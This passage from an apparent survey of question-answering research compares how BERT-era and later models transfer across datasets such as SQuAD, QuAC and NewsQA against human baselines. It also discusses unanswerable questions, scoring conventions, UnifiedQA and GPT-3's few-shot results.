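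Systems that did best on the training datasets also tended to do best on the held-out ones. In Yogatama and colleagues' study, however, a network built on ELMo, an earlier pretrained model, had scored below BERT on SQuAD but above it on QA-ZRE, by 60.2 to 55.3.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from better pretraining. The top three systems replaced BERT with XLNet, a newer pretrained model, and D-Net combined XLNet with ERNIE 2.0, another pretrained model. Methods aimed specifically at transfer added less. One team trained its model so that a second network could not predict which dataset a question came from, hoping to remove the model's reliance on patterns specific to particular datasets. This raised the score by 1.9 points with the smaller BERT but only 0.4 with the larger one.

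To test whether the weaker models mainly lacked a little experience with the new datasets, Fisch and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger BERT separately on the development questions of six held-out datasets, each with between 674 and 2,948 questions. Its score rose by only 4.6 points on average, and D-Net, which had not trained on any of those questions, still did better on five of the six. If fine-tuning had restored BERT's score, that would have suggested that the likely problem was too narrow a range of training data.

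### When a model can decline to answer

The competition left out unanswerable questions, but Sen and Saffari (2020) included them. They fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets and tested each model on all five. One of the datasets was SQuAD 2.0, which includes more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to look answerable from the passage (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*). On these questions, a system scores 100 if it declines to answer and zero otherwise.

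| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Each model scored lower on the four datasets it was not trained on than models trained on those datasets did. Sen and Saffari concluded that performance does not carry over from one dataset to another. However, some of the scores are close to what a program would get without reading anything.

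*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20.2% of the dataset's questions have no answer. A program that always declined to answer would therefore score 20.2. The four models trained on other datasets scored between 20.2 and 21.6, so they may have declined nearly every question. In SQuAD 2.0's development set, 5,945 of 11,873 questions are unanswerable, so always declining would score about 50. The TriviaQA model's score of 49.8 could therefore come from reading the passages, from declining to answer, or from both.

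QuAC was also unusually hard in this experiment because Sen and Saffari treated each question separately. Choi and colleagues had collected QuAC's questions as whole conversations, and in a sample of 100 questions they found that 86% depended on context, such as an earlier question or the subject of the article. For example, "What were the books about?" is hard to answer without knowing which books the question refers to.

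Three studies measured transfer from SQuAD to QuAC. Yogatama and colleagues trained on the older SQuAD, removed unanswerable questions, and reported an F1 score of 56.2. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, used an older network than BERT, kept the unanswerable questions, and reported 34.3. Sen and Saffari reported 20.2. The treatment of unanswerable questions probably explains much of the spread. It may not explain all of it, since Yogatama and colleagues also reported an exact match of 43.9, which is surprisingly high for a model trained on SQuAD's short answers.

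The datasets also differ in why questions have no answer. Yatskar examined questions from 50 passages in each dataset. In QuAC, the person asking could not see the text, and 71% of the questions marked unanswerable were reasonable ones that the text did not cover. Only 16% were of this kind in SQuAD 2.0, where many others rested on a false premise or combined names in a nonsensical way. CoQA, another set of conversations, had almost no unanswerable questions, and a model trained on it scored 38.1 on SQuAD 2.0, well below the 50 it would have scored by declining every question. A person who had seen only CoQA would also have little reason to expect half the questions in a new set to be unanswerable, and neither a person nor a model could learn this from the passages. After further training on SQuAD 2.0, the CoQA model scored 72.5, two points above a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 alone, so its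 CoQA training was useful once it had adjusted to the new questions.

### Removing information from the questions and passages

Sen and Saffari also tested whether models trained on normal examples used the shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in SQuAD systems. In one test they shuffled the sentences in each passage. In another they cut each question down to its first word or removed it altogether.

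| Dataset | Unchanged | Sentences shuffled | First word of question | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

Shuffling lowered the SQuAD model's score by only about five points. Sen and Saffari infer that many questions do not require understanding how the passage fits together. This seems right, but the result is better evidence about the questions than about the model, because a careful person could also find the answer in a shuffled passage if one sentence contains it. Sen and Saffari did not test people, so we cannot tell whether people would have lost more points.

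Without questions, the model scored 49.5 on SQuAD, which is 65% of its normal score but also almost exactly what it would get by declining every time. Declining is the right response to a blank question, so the result is less bad than it looks. Sen and Saffari noticed that the model did better with no question than with one word because it got more of the unanswerable questions right. In Kaushik and Lipton's earlier test on the original SQuAD, where every question had an answer, a strong system given only the passage scored 14.8. On QuAC, the score of 20.2 without questions also matches the dataset's share of unanswerable questions.

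The first-word results are better evidence of a shortcut. On Natural Questions, the model scored 50.3 when it received only the question's first word, such as "who" or "when". A simple program scored 35.9 by returning the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. A model can get part of its score on this dataset just by finding something of the right type.

In a third test, Sen and Saffari trained new models after replacing the answers to some answerable questions with random text from the same passage. With half of these answers replaced, F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9. With 90% replaced, it was still 32.1, while F1 on TriviaQA fell from 46.8 to zero. They thought a model was unlikely to learn anything from random text, and took SQuAD's 32.1 as a sign that some of its questions are trivially easy. The model may instead have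 learned from the correct answers that remained. SQuAD 2.0 has about 87,000 answerable training questions, so nearly 9,000 kept their correct answers, and the random answers had no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

Unanswerable training questions can also make a model appear to understand negation. Sen and Saffari changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader?" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and checked whether each model still gave the original answer. Models trained on the other datasets mostly did, with F1 against the original answers at 48% to 94% of its usual level. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never did, but 85% of that dataset's training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, so the model could have succeeded by declining to answer any question containing "n't".

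### How much of the loss comes from conventions

The main objection to all these results is that datasets differ in which answers they accept as well as in what a reader has to understand. A model can find the right fact and still lose most of the credit because it phrases the answer in the style of the dataset it was trained on.

Answer length alone can have a large effect. If a system gives *m* correct words and the reference answer contains those words among *n*, the formula for F1 simplifies to

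$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

A three-word answer, the typical length in SQuAD, scores an F1 of about 35 out of 100 against a 14-word QuAC reference, even if all three words appear in the reference. A model trained on SQuAD could therefore lose nearly two-thirds of the available F1 on a typical QuAC question without misreading anything.

NewsQA's answers average four words, so by the same formula a correct three-word answer would score 6/7, or about 86. The model trained on NewsQA scored 60.1 in Sen and Saffari's table. If answer length were the only problem, the SQuAD model would have scored about 86% of that, or 52, but it scored 41.1. This calculation is rough, because answer lengths vary around their averages and NewsQA also has unanswerable questions, but a one-word difference in typical length is too small to account for the whole loss.

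Exact match can exaggerate the loss on a new dataset because it gives no credit for answers that only partly match the reference. Talmor and Berant's average loss of 31.5% is measured in exact match. Yogatama and colleagues' SQuAD model scored 8 points lower on exact match than on F1 when tested on SQuAD, but 22 points lower on TriviaQA, where its exact match was 13.4 and its F1 was 35.6. Many of its TriviaQA answers evidently overlapped with the reference without matching it. Partial matches don't explain most of the loss, however, since F1 was still only 35.6 and TriviaQA's answers are about as short as SQuAD's.

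People also lose points because of answer conventions. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced another set of trivia questions, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" when the reference answer was "zero". In *SearchQA* (2017), volunteers did much worse than the dataset's makers had expected, particularly on longer answers, though tiredness may have contributed. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart of SQuAD, reports nearly the same human F1 on both datasets but a 6% difference in exact match. Choi and colleagues judged exact match not useful for QuAC because its long answers have no clear boundaries. They reported a human F1 of 74.6 over all its questions.

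Models can also gain from learning annotators' conventions. Talmor and Berant report that their model trained on several datasets, including NewsQA, beat the human exact-match score on NewsQA by 52.3 to 46.5. On F1, people were ahead by 69.4 to 67.4. The model was apparently better than people at marking the exact words that NewsQA's annotators would have marked, but no better at finding the right part of the article.

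The scoring problem has become more serious with newer models, which write free-form answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people judge 1,288 answers from eight language models released in 2023 and 2024. Exact match had a correlation of 0.22 with these judgements and F1 had 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the best of three other language models used as judges. On HotpotQA, one of the eight models, Qwen 2 72B, had an exact match of 38.4, but the language model judge accepted 91.5% of its answers. Typical "errors" included a full sentence about two field goals where the reference answer was "2". The problem affects BERT's scores less, because BERT could only select words from the passage. For a current model, a low exact match on an old dataset is weak evidence that it misunderstood the questions.

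Further training on the target dataset can remove a mismatch in conventions, so it partly tests the objection. The two main results point in different directions, and neither is decisive. On WikiHop, further training raised scores from 12.6 to about 50, and Talmor and Berant concluded that the mismatch in question language had caused the failure, not a weakness in the model. However, the models had up to 15,000 examples, which can teach a model much more than the form of an answer. In the 2019 competition, the same kind of training raised scores by only 4.6 points, but those models had already trained on six datasets with different conventions, so they may have had less left to learn about conventions.

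The comparison with TriviaQA's documents is the best evidence against the objection. When the documents changed but the questions and style of answer did not, exact match fell by 14% to 20% in relative terms. Part of the loss between datasets therefore comes from the text itself, at least for models of BERT's generation. The larger losses, such as from SQuAD to SearchQA, also reflect differences in questions, skills, answer length and rules on declining to answer, and these effects cannot be reliably separated using the four studies.

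None of these studies asked people who had practised on one dataset to answer questions from another, so their results cannot show whether people's scores would have dropped less than the models' did. UnifiedQA, a 2020 model, was trained on several question formats to try to reduce the models' losses. Also in 2020, Miller and colleagues compared models with people by having both answer new questions written under SQuAD's instructions, with only the source of the text changed.

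## 2020: People and models on the same new questions

The cross-dataset studies of 2019 and 2020 changed the text, questions and answer conventions all at once and did not test people. Miller and colleagues kept SQuAD's procedure and changed only the source of the passages. They ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions, and three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set.

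### Four test sets from one procedure

One of the new sets uses Wikipedia, like SQuAD. Miller and colleagues used versions of the articles from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later edits would not add differences between the two sets. The other sets use *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so the researchers joined some of them to the next paragraph before choosing passages that matched SQuAD's in length.

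| New test set | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 |
| *New York Times* | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 |

Crowd workers wrote and answered the questions using SQuAD's original interface, instructions and time limits. They earned $9.60 an hour, which is SQuAD's rate adjusted for inflation. The procedure differed from the original in two small ways. The researchers hired workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk because the platform used for SQuAD no longer existed, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The new Wikipedia set shows how much these differences matter, because its text comes from the same source as SQuAD's.

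SQuAD's leaderboard required every team to upload a working program, so Miller and colleagues could run each system exactly as submitted. The systems ranged from the 2016 BiDAF network to XLNet, which had the highest SQuAD score in their collection.

### Separating the causes of a drop

A lower score on a new test set can have several causes, and Miller and colleagues separate three of them. Let *S* be the old test set and *D* the source it came from, meaning everything SQuAD's procedure could have produced. Let *S′* and *D′* be the new test set and its source. If *F* is a system's score, then

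$$F_S - F_{S'} = (F_S - F_D) + (F_D - F_{D'}) + (F_{D'} - F_{S'})$$

The paper writes the same identity with errors in place of scores. Each bracket has a name:

- The adaptivity gap, *F* on *S* minus *F* on *D*, is the part of the old score that a system owes to tuning on the particular questions in the old test set.
- The distribution gap, *F* on *D* minus *F* on *D′*, is the effect of moving to a different source.
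- The generalization gap, *F* on *D′* minus *F* on *S′*, comes from the luck of the draw in picking the new questions.

The identity is always true because the middle terms cancel. Nobody can observe a system's score on a whole source, so the experiment has to estimate the gaps indirectly. With thousands of new questions, sampling causes little random variation in the score. The source hardly changes on the new Wikipedia set, so a drop there mostly reflects over-tuning, plus any effect of the new crowd workers. A further drop on Amazon reviews reflects the change of text.

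For example, one large BERT system scored an F1 of 92.7 on SQuAD, 90.8 on the new Wikipedia questions and 80.8 on the Amazon questions. Of the 11.9 points it lost in total, 1.9 were lost on the new Wikipedia questions and the other 10.0 came with the change to product reviews. The margin of error on each new score is a little over half a point.

Scores drop by only 1.5 points on average, which suggests a small adaptivity gap. There was good reason to expect a larger one. Teams could not see SQuAD's test answers, but for years they had seen their test scores and kept the designs that did well. If that had inflated the scores, later systems should have gained more, and a plot of new scores against old ones should flatten near the top, but the plot is almost a straight line.

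The slope of that line is 0.92, so stronger systems lost slightly more. XLNet lost 2.7 points and BiDAF 0.7. The human scores suggest a cause other than mild over-tuning, though over-tuning could also produce this pattern. People also lost 2.7 points between SQuAD's development set and the new Wikipedia questions, and nobody had selected them for their scores on the old test. The new set probably has a few more questions with faulty or unusual reference answers. A strong reader would lose more points on those than a weak one, who would have missed many of them anyway. When Miller and colleagues filtered out malformed questions and answers, the systems' scores rose by 0.86 points on average. Part of that rise may have come from the filtered set's larger share of questions on which all annotators agreed.

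They also compared scores on SQuAD's public development set with scores on its private test set. Only three systems deviated from the trend, and all three had been trained directly on the development questions.

### People and models on the new sources

The table gives F1 scores for people and some of the systems. XLNet-123 is a variant of XLNet. Delphi is Apple's entry in the 2019 competition.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
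|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| BERT, large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, people and XLNet were nearly tied, at 92.4 and 92.3. On the Amazon questions, people scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. Crowd workers produced both sets using the same procedure, so neither their instructions nor the scoring rules can explain the ten-point gap.

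XLNet is a poor example, though, because something was wrong with that particular system. Its exact match on the newspaper questions was 50.9, while XLNet-123 reached 86.0. Its F1 was still 84.4, so it usually found the right place in the passage but often marked the wrong beginning or end. Miller and colleagues call it a clear outlier, and converting unusual characters and punctuation to standard ones did not fix the problem. XLNet-123 is a fairer example. It lost 6.5 points between the new Wikipedia questions and the Amazon ones, while the large BERT system lost 10.0 and people lost 0.3.

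Across all the systems, the average drop from the original SQuAD score was 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Some copies of the abstract give 3.0, 12.6 and 14.0, probably from an earlier draft. This report uses the larger figures because they appear in both the full paper and the published proceedings, and they fit the scores listed for each system. The averages cover four years of systems, many of them weak, so they overstate the drop for the best systems of 2019.

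The models scored about as well on the newspaper questions as on the new Wikipedia questions. XLNet-123 gained 0.6 points and the large BERT system lost 0.2. People gained 2.6 points, so the models did worse relative to people mainly because people improved. The newspaper questions may have been easier in a way that helped people but not the models.

How stable people's scores are also depends on the measure. Averaged over the three people, exact match was 89.4 on SQuAD, 83.7 on the new Wikipedia questions and 80.1 on the Amazon ones. Between the new Wikipedia questions and the Amazon ones, people lost 3.6 points, XLNet-123 lost 11.3 and the large BERT system lost 15.2. People evidently still found the right words in a product review but agreed less often with the crowd workers about where an answer starts and stops. So the conventions for answers can change a little even when the written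 instructions stay the same.

The human figures are also less precise than the models', because each person answered only a sample of the questions. The 95% margin of error on one person's F1 is about 1.3 points or slightly more. Two of the three people scored within 0.1 points of their new Wikipedia result on the Amazon set, and the third scored 1.1 points lower. These results are compatible with a true human loss of about a point, but not with a loss as large as XLNet-123's.

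### A straight line from old scores to new ones

A system's SQuAD score predicted its score on the new sets well. Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line for each new set, with these results:

| New test set | Slope | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Years of work on SQuAD had therefore produced systems that were also better at answering questions about newspapers, forum posts and product reviews. This counts against the harshest explanation of the earlier failures, that higher scores came only from SQuAD's quirks. SQuAD scores predicted performance less well on the passages to which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences in 2017, with an R² of 0.73, than on ordinary text from other sources.

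A slope of 1.36 means that one more point on SQuAD came with 1.36 more points on Amazon, so the gap seems to close as systems improve. That may only be an effect of the scale. Scores bunch up near 100, so the same difference in performance shows up as fewer points there than in the middle of the range. Miller and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0 and 100:

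$$z = \Phi^{-1}(F_1/100)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 50 becomes 0, a score of 84 becomes about 1, and a score of 98 becomes about 2, so going from 84 to 98 counts as much as going from 50 to 84. The straight line fits the Amazon scores better on this scale, with an R² of 0.94 and a slope of 0.95.

| | Drop from SQuAD to Amazon, in F1 points | The same drop on the probit scale |
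|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BERT, large | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-123 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| People | 3.0 | 0.24 |

On this scale, moving to product reviews lowered systems' scores by almost the same amount after three years of progress as before, although better systems made fewer mistakes everywhere. People lost less than systems did; on the ordinary scale, a system on the line with people's SQuAD score would score somewhere in the low 80s on Amazon, about ten points below people. Researchers call such a distance above the line effective robustness, and Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, later looked for it in more than 350 models.

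### Explanations that did not work

Harder questions about Reddit posts and reviews may explain some of the systems' losses, but the human scores limit how much. If the new questions were very ambiguous or had bad reference answers, people would have lost points too. People scored 92.1 on Amazon, so most of the best systems' losses were avoidable.

The questions could still be of a kind that is harder for models in particular. To test this, Miller and colleagues sorted the questions into types and asked what would happen if only the mix of types changed. If a system scores *F* with index *t* on questions of type *t* in SQuAD, and the new set has a share *w′* with index *t* of that type, its predicted score is

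$$\hat{F} = \sum_t w'_t F_t$$

In their example, a system scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places. With equal numbers of each, its overall score is 87.5. With 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 82.5.

Scores on Reddit fell by an average of 14.0 points. The change in answer types predicted a drop of only 2 to 3 points, and changes in how much a question's grammar differs from the passage's grammar predicted a drop of 1.9 points. The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand for the reasoning they required. The share that needed outside knowledge to connect their wording with the passage's rose from 8.3% in SQuAD to 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon, but the predicted effect on scores was close to zero. Small differences in the number of words or sentences per passage did not explain the drops either. Removing malformed questions from the Amazon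 set changed the average score by less than 0.1.

The method can only detect a change in the mix of question types. It assumes that a system does equally well on questions about places whether the passage is an encyclopedia entry or a complaint about a product, which may be false. The estimates for reasoning are also rough, because 8.3% of 192 is only 16 questions. The results rule out a simple shift towards types known to be hard, but the vocabulary and style of the new text remain possible causes. Models' scores fell proportionally less on questions where the crowd workers had all given the same answer, so part of the drop came from subtle or ambiguous questions.

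### Who the people were

The three participants were graduate students and postdocs running the study. Each had practised on 500 questions from SQuAD's training set but on none from newspapers, Reddit or Amazon. This made the comparison fair to the models in one respect, since they had also trained on SQuAD and were tested on the other sources without further training. However, the models had more than 87,000 training examples.

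The three researchers, who had practiced, reached an F1 of 95.1 on SQuAD, compared with 86.8 for its original crowd workers. Practice may explain much of the gap, but the two figures come from different parts of SQuAD, and the researchers also had more education than a typical crowd worker, knew the dataset well and had strong reasons to concentrate. Their score is evidence of what careful people can do, but weak evidence of how well the average reader would do.

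For transfer, the size of the drop in score matters more than the score itself. The researchers' practice on SQuAD cannot have hidden a drop on the new sources. If anything, it would have made the drop larger, because it favoured SQuAD's style. Their stake in the outcome is a greater concern. They could not influence the reference answers, which came from crowd workers, but they knew which passages came from Amazon and could have read those more carefully. Three colleagues from one university also can't show how much the drop varies from person to person. A larger group of outsiders with the same 500 practice questions would settle both points.

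The study also does not show how well people would do if they switched datasets. Different groups of people produced the human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, so the ten-point gap does not show that any one reader would lose that much by moving to NewsQA. The three researchers' scores held steady on Amazon reviews, but might not have on a dataset with different rules about what to mark.

### How other studies prepared and paid people

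Two other benchmarks show how much human baselines differ. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well crowd workers do on GLUE, a collection of nine tasks on sentences and sentence pairs. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder successor and similarly measured how well people do on some of its tasks.

| Baseline | Who answered | Practice with answers shown | Hourly pay | Answer scored |
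|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | Crowd workers | None | $9 | One worker's |
| Nangia and Bowman | Crowd workers | 20 examples per task | $7.60 in practice, $17 in the test | Majority of five |
| *SuperGLUE* | Crowd workers at or above the median in practice | Yes | $23.75 | Majority of five |
| Miller and colleagues | Three of the researchers | 500 examples | Not a paid task | Each person's, then averaged |

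A majority vote removes one person's slips, so it should score higher than a typical individual. Using only the better half of the workers raises the score further. A "human score" can therefore come from anything between one hurried worker and a small group of selected workers, and a system might beat one human score but not another on the same questions.

Nangia and Bowman's workers scored 87.1 on GLUE overall, ahead of 80.5 for a large BERT and 83.9 for the best system at the time, but they scored below both systems on three tasks. The clearest case was judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where people had an F1 of 59.5 and BERT 72.1. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had 20 examples and short instructions. Nangia and Bowman say they could not work out instructions that matched the labels. The result therefore reflects access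 to a labelling convention at least as much as understanding.

To check this, they looked only at questions all five workers had agreed on. People's average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap widened from 6.6 points to 10.2. They took the wider gap as a sign that vague guidelines had held people back, although choosing questions people agree on also favours people.

Nangia and Bowman also tested BERT with less training data, to reduce its advantage over people. With 500 examples per task, BERT's average fell from 80.5 to 68.5, and its score on the Quora task fell below the human score. Its score fell less on a task derived from SQuAD, which involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT scored 92.7 on that task with the full 108,000 examples and 85.7 with 500. Nangia and Bowman suggest that this is partly because BERT's pretraining text and the task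 both come from Wikipedia.

Expertise also affects people's scores. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowd workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics doctoral students had earlier scored 71.3.

The number of questions in a sample can matter as much as which questions are chosen. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims that systems had overtaken people, objects that some of SuperGLUE's human scores rest on 100 test questions per task. If people are right 90% of the time, a score from 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. In 2020 the T5 model scored 0.9 points below people on SuperGLUE overall, a difference too small to establish much with samples of that size.

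More recent guidance concentrates on reporting. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological topics, developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers also report any differences between the human test and the model's, or explain why there is no human comparison and offer another reference point. Miller and colleagues give most of this information for their own baseline. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues found widespread under-reporting in studies from 2023 to 2025 in which people only rated a model's output and did not take a test.

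### What people and models had read before

Even without practice on SQuAD, a person has had relevant training. The three researchers had been reading for decades and had surely seen newspapers, forum posts and product reviews before the test. The Amazon passages therefore gave them new questions about a familiar kind of text, whereas a system whose question-answering examples all concerned Wikipedia had no practice answering questions about reviews. On this view, the comparison shows the effect of wide reading and leaves open whether people would generalise better than systems from the same experience.

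The number of words encountered does not explain why people were more consistent than XLNet, because XLNet was trained on far more text than a person encounters growing up. Linzen estimates that its pretraining text contained about 13 billion words, at least 130 times as many as he thinks a person encounters before adulthood. The ratio is much higher for many people. He cites an estimate of 3 million words a year for children in poorer Western families, or 54 million by the age of 18.

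Linzen concludes that a leaderboard that ignores systems' training text can't separate the effect of a system's design from that of the amount of data and computing power behind it. He proposes pretraining all systems on the same text, including versions of it below 100 million words, and teaching them each task from a different dataset than the one used for the test. The researchers came close to the second proposal when they practiced on SQuAD and then took a test on Amazon reviews. Nobody has applied the first proposal to people, and Linzen jokes that giving human annotators as many examples as the models get would be an "entertaining though somewhat cruel experiment".

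One objection to counting words is that people also learn from seeing and doing things, so any comparison with text-only systems is meaningless. Linzen accepts that children have other sources of information but doubts that any plausible amount of it could make up for the difference between 50 million words and T5's 130 billion. He wants researchers to test this by training models on images and other data alongside text, and until they do, his doubt is only a reasonable guess.

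Besides the quantity of text, its subject and how a system uses it also matter. BERT did well on the Wikipedia-based task in GLUE, which suggests that pretraining on the same kind of text helps. Fine-tuning may also fail to draw on what a model could have learned. Linzen describes a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. It tended to accept that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective". Extra training examples that depended on word order made its judgements more like people's, so BERT was able to use word order but had relied on easier cues. A person would start by assuming that word order matters. Linzen attributes such assumptions to some mixture of what people are born with and their experience of many different problems.

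The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether a finished system can be relied on when the text changes. The systems of 2019 were clearly less reliable than the three researchers, and for this question it doesn't matter that people have a lifetime of reading behind them. The other question is which kind of learner gets more out of the same experience. The study's results can't settle that, because people and models differed in how much they had read, what they had read and how many SQuAD questions they had practised on. The scores also don't show how well the language models of 2026 would do, because their pretraining covers far more of the web than BERT's did.

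Miller and colleagues tested once whether training on a wider range of questions helps. Delphi, which was trained on six datasets, scored 4.5 points lower on the Amazon questions than on the new Wikipedia ones, a smaller drop than XLNet-123's. On both Reddit and Amazon, it beat every system trained on SQuAD alone. Four other systems from the same competition dropped by 8.6 to 11.1 points, about as much as the large BERT system.

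## 2020–2022: Training on many question sets at once and on written instructions

If training on one dataset teaches a system that dataset's quirks, an obvious remedy is to train on several datasets at once. Training on *k* datasets together means adjusting the parameters θ to reduce the average of the errors on all of them:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i(\theta)$$

A rule such as "pick the nearest date" reduces error on some datasets but increases it on others, so training on many datasets at once favours rules that work on all of them. However, a large network can learn to recognise which dataset a question comes from and apply a different shortcut to each, so researchers still have to test the trained network on datasets outside the training mix.

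The mixtures of 2019 had raised zero-shot scores somewhat, but they contained only extractive questions. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers added other question formats, and then other tasks that they described to the model in words.

### Four formats in one model

Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFIEDQA*, argued that the reading and reasoning behind an answer are much the same whatever the format of the question. In practice, the formats had kept systems apart. An extractive system marks a start and an end in the passage, which is no use for a yes-or-no question. UnifiedQA avoids this by building on T5, a pretrained model that takes in text and writes text. The conversion works as follows:

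1. The question comes first.
2. If there are answer options, they follow after a line break, labelled (A), (B) and so on.
3. If there is a passage, it comes last, after another line break.
4. The model learns to write the answer as plain text. This is a phrase from the passage for an extractive question, a phrase that need not appear there for an "abstractive" one, the wording of the right option for multiple choice, or simply "yes" or "no".

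Given the question "What does photosynthesis produce that helps plants grow?" and four options, the model should write "sugar". The input does not include the name of the dataset or the format.

The training mix had eight datasets: two versions of SQuAD, one abstractive dataset about stories, four multiple-choice datasets and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Khashabi and colleagues drew equally from each, so that SQuAD's 87,000 questions would not outweigh a dataset with 1,400. They used the T5 model with 11 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained four more models in the same way, each on one format.

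They then tested all five models on 12 datasets outside the mix. Four of these are contrast sets, in which experts altered questions from an existing dataset to break its usual patterns. The last column gives the best earlier system, which had been trained on the target dataset or, for a contrast set, on the original dataset.

| Dataset | Best single-format model | UnifiedQA | Earlier system with target training |
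|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 58.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 |
| Quoref | 68.2 | 63.5 | 86.1 |
| Quoref contrast set | 58.0 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| ROPES | 61.0 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| ROPES contrast set | 44.4 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| DROP | 30.7 | 32.5 | 89.1 |
| DROP contrast set | 37.2 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| QASC | 67.9 | 68.5 | 85.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.9 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| BoolQ, reworded | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 78.6 | 80.4 | 71.1 |
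| MultiRC (yes/no part) | 91.7 | 59.9 | – |

UnifiedQA beat every single-format model on nine of the 12 datasets, though three of those wins were by less than a point. Its average was 60.7, compared with 45.8 for the best single-format model, but most of that lead comes from being able to answer in any format. The extractive model, for instance, scored 12.8 on the BoolQ contrast set because it rarely produced a "yes" or "no". If we instead use the model trained on each dataset's own format, the average is about 59. Two of the "unseen" datasets are also variants of BoolQ, which was in the training mix.

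Single-format models scored highest on Quoref, its contrast set and MultiRC. Khashabi and colleagues say that narrower training is better only when the training and test datasets are very similar, as with SQuAD and Quoref. On MultiRC, the yes-or-no model may have scored highest because its answer format was fixed.

On six of the 12 datasets, at least one model trained on a single dataset beat UnifiedQA. The model trained only on the original SQuAD scored 62.5 on NewsQA and 71.5 on Quoref, and the one trained only on RACE, the English exams, scored 72.1 on ROPES. This comparison favors the single-dataset models, since nobody would know beforehand which one to pick, but it shows that adding datasets can lower scores. One likely cause is SQuAD 2.0, which trains a model to decline to answer some questions. Leaving it out of the mix raised UnifiedQA's score on the original SQuAD, where every question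 has an answer, from 93.4 to 95.3.

Scores on two other datasets fell sharply when each was left out of training. Without BoolQ, the only yes-or-no dataset, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3, far below the 50 or so that guessing "yes" or "no" would give. The model did not learn to answer "yes" or "no" from the seven other datasets, though a person can learn this from one sentence of instructions. Without SQuAD 2.0, the score on that dataset fell from 89.6 to 47.3.

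### GPT-3 without fine-tuning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. The paper opens with much the same contrast between people and fine-tuned systems as Linzen's. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, giving it an instruction alone, one worked example, or as many examples as fitted in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

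| Dataset | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, without documents | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions, without documents | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
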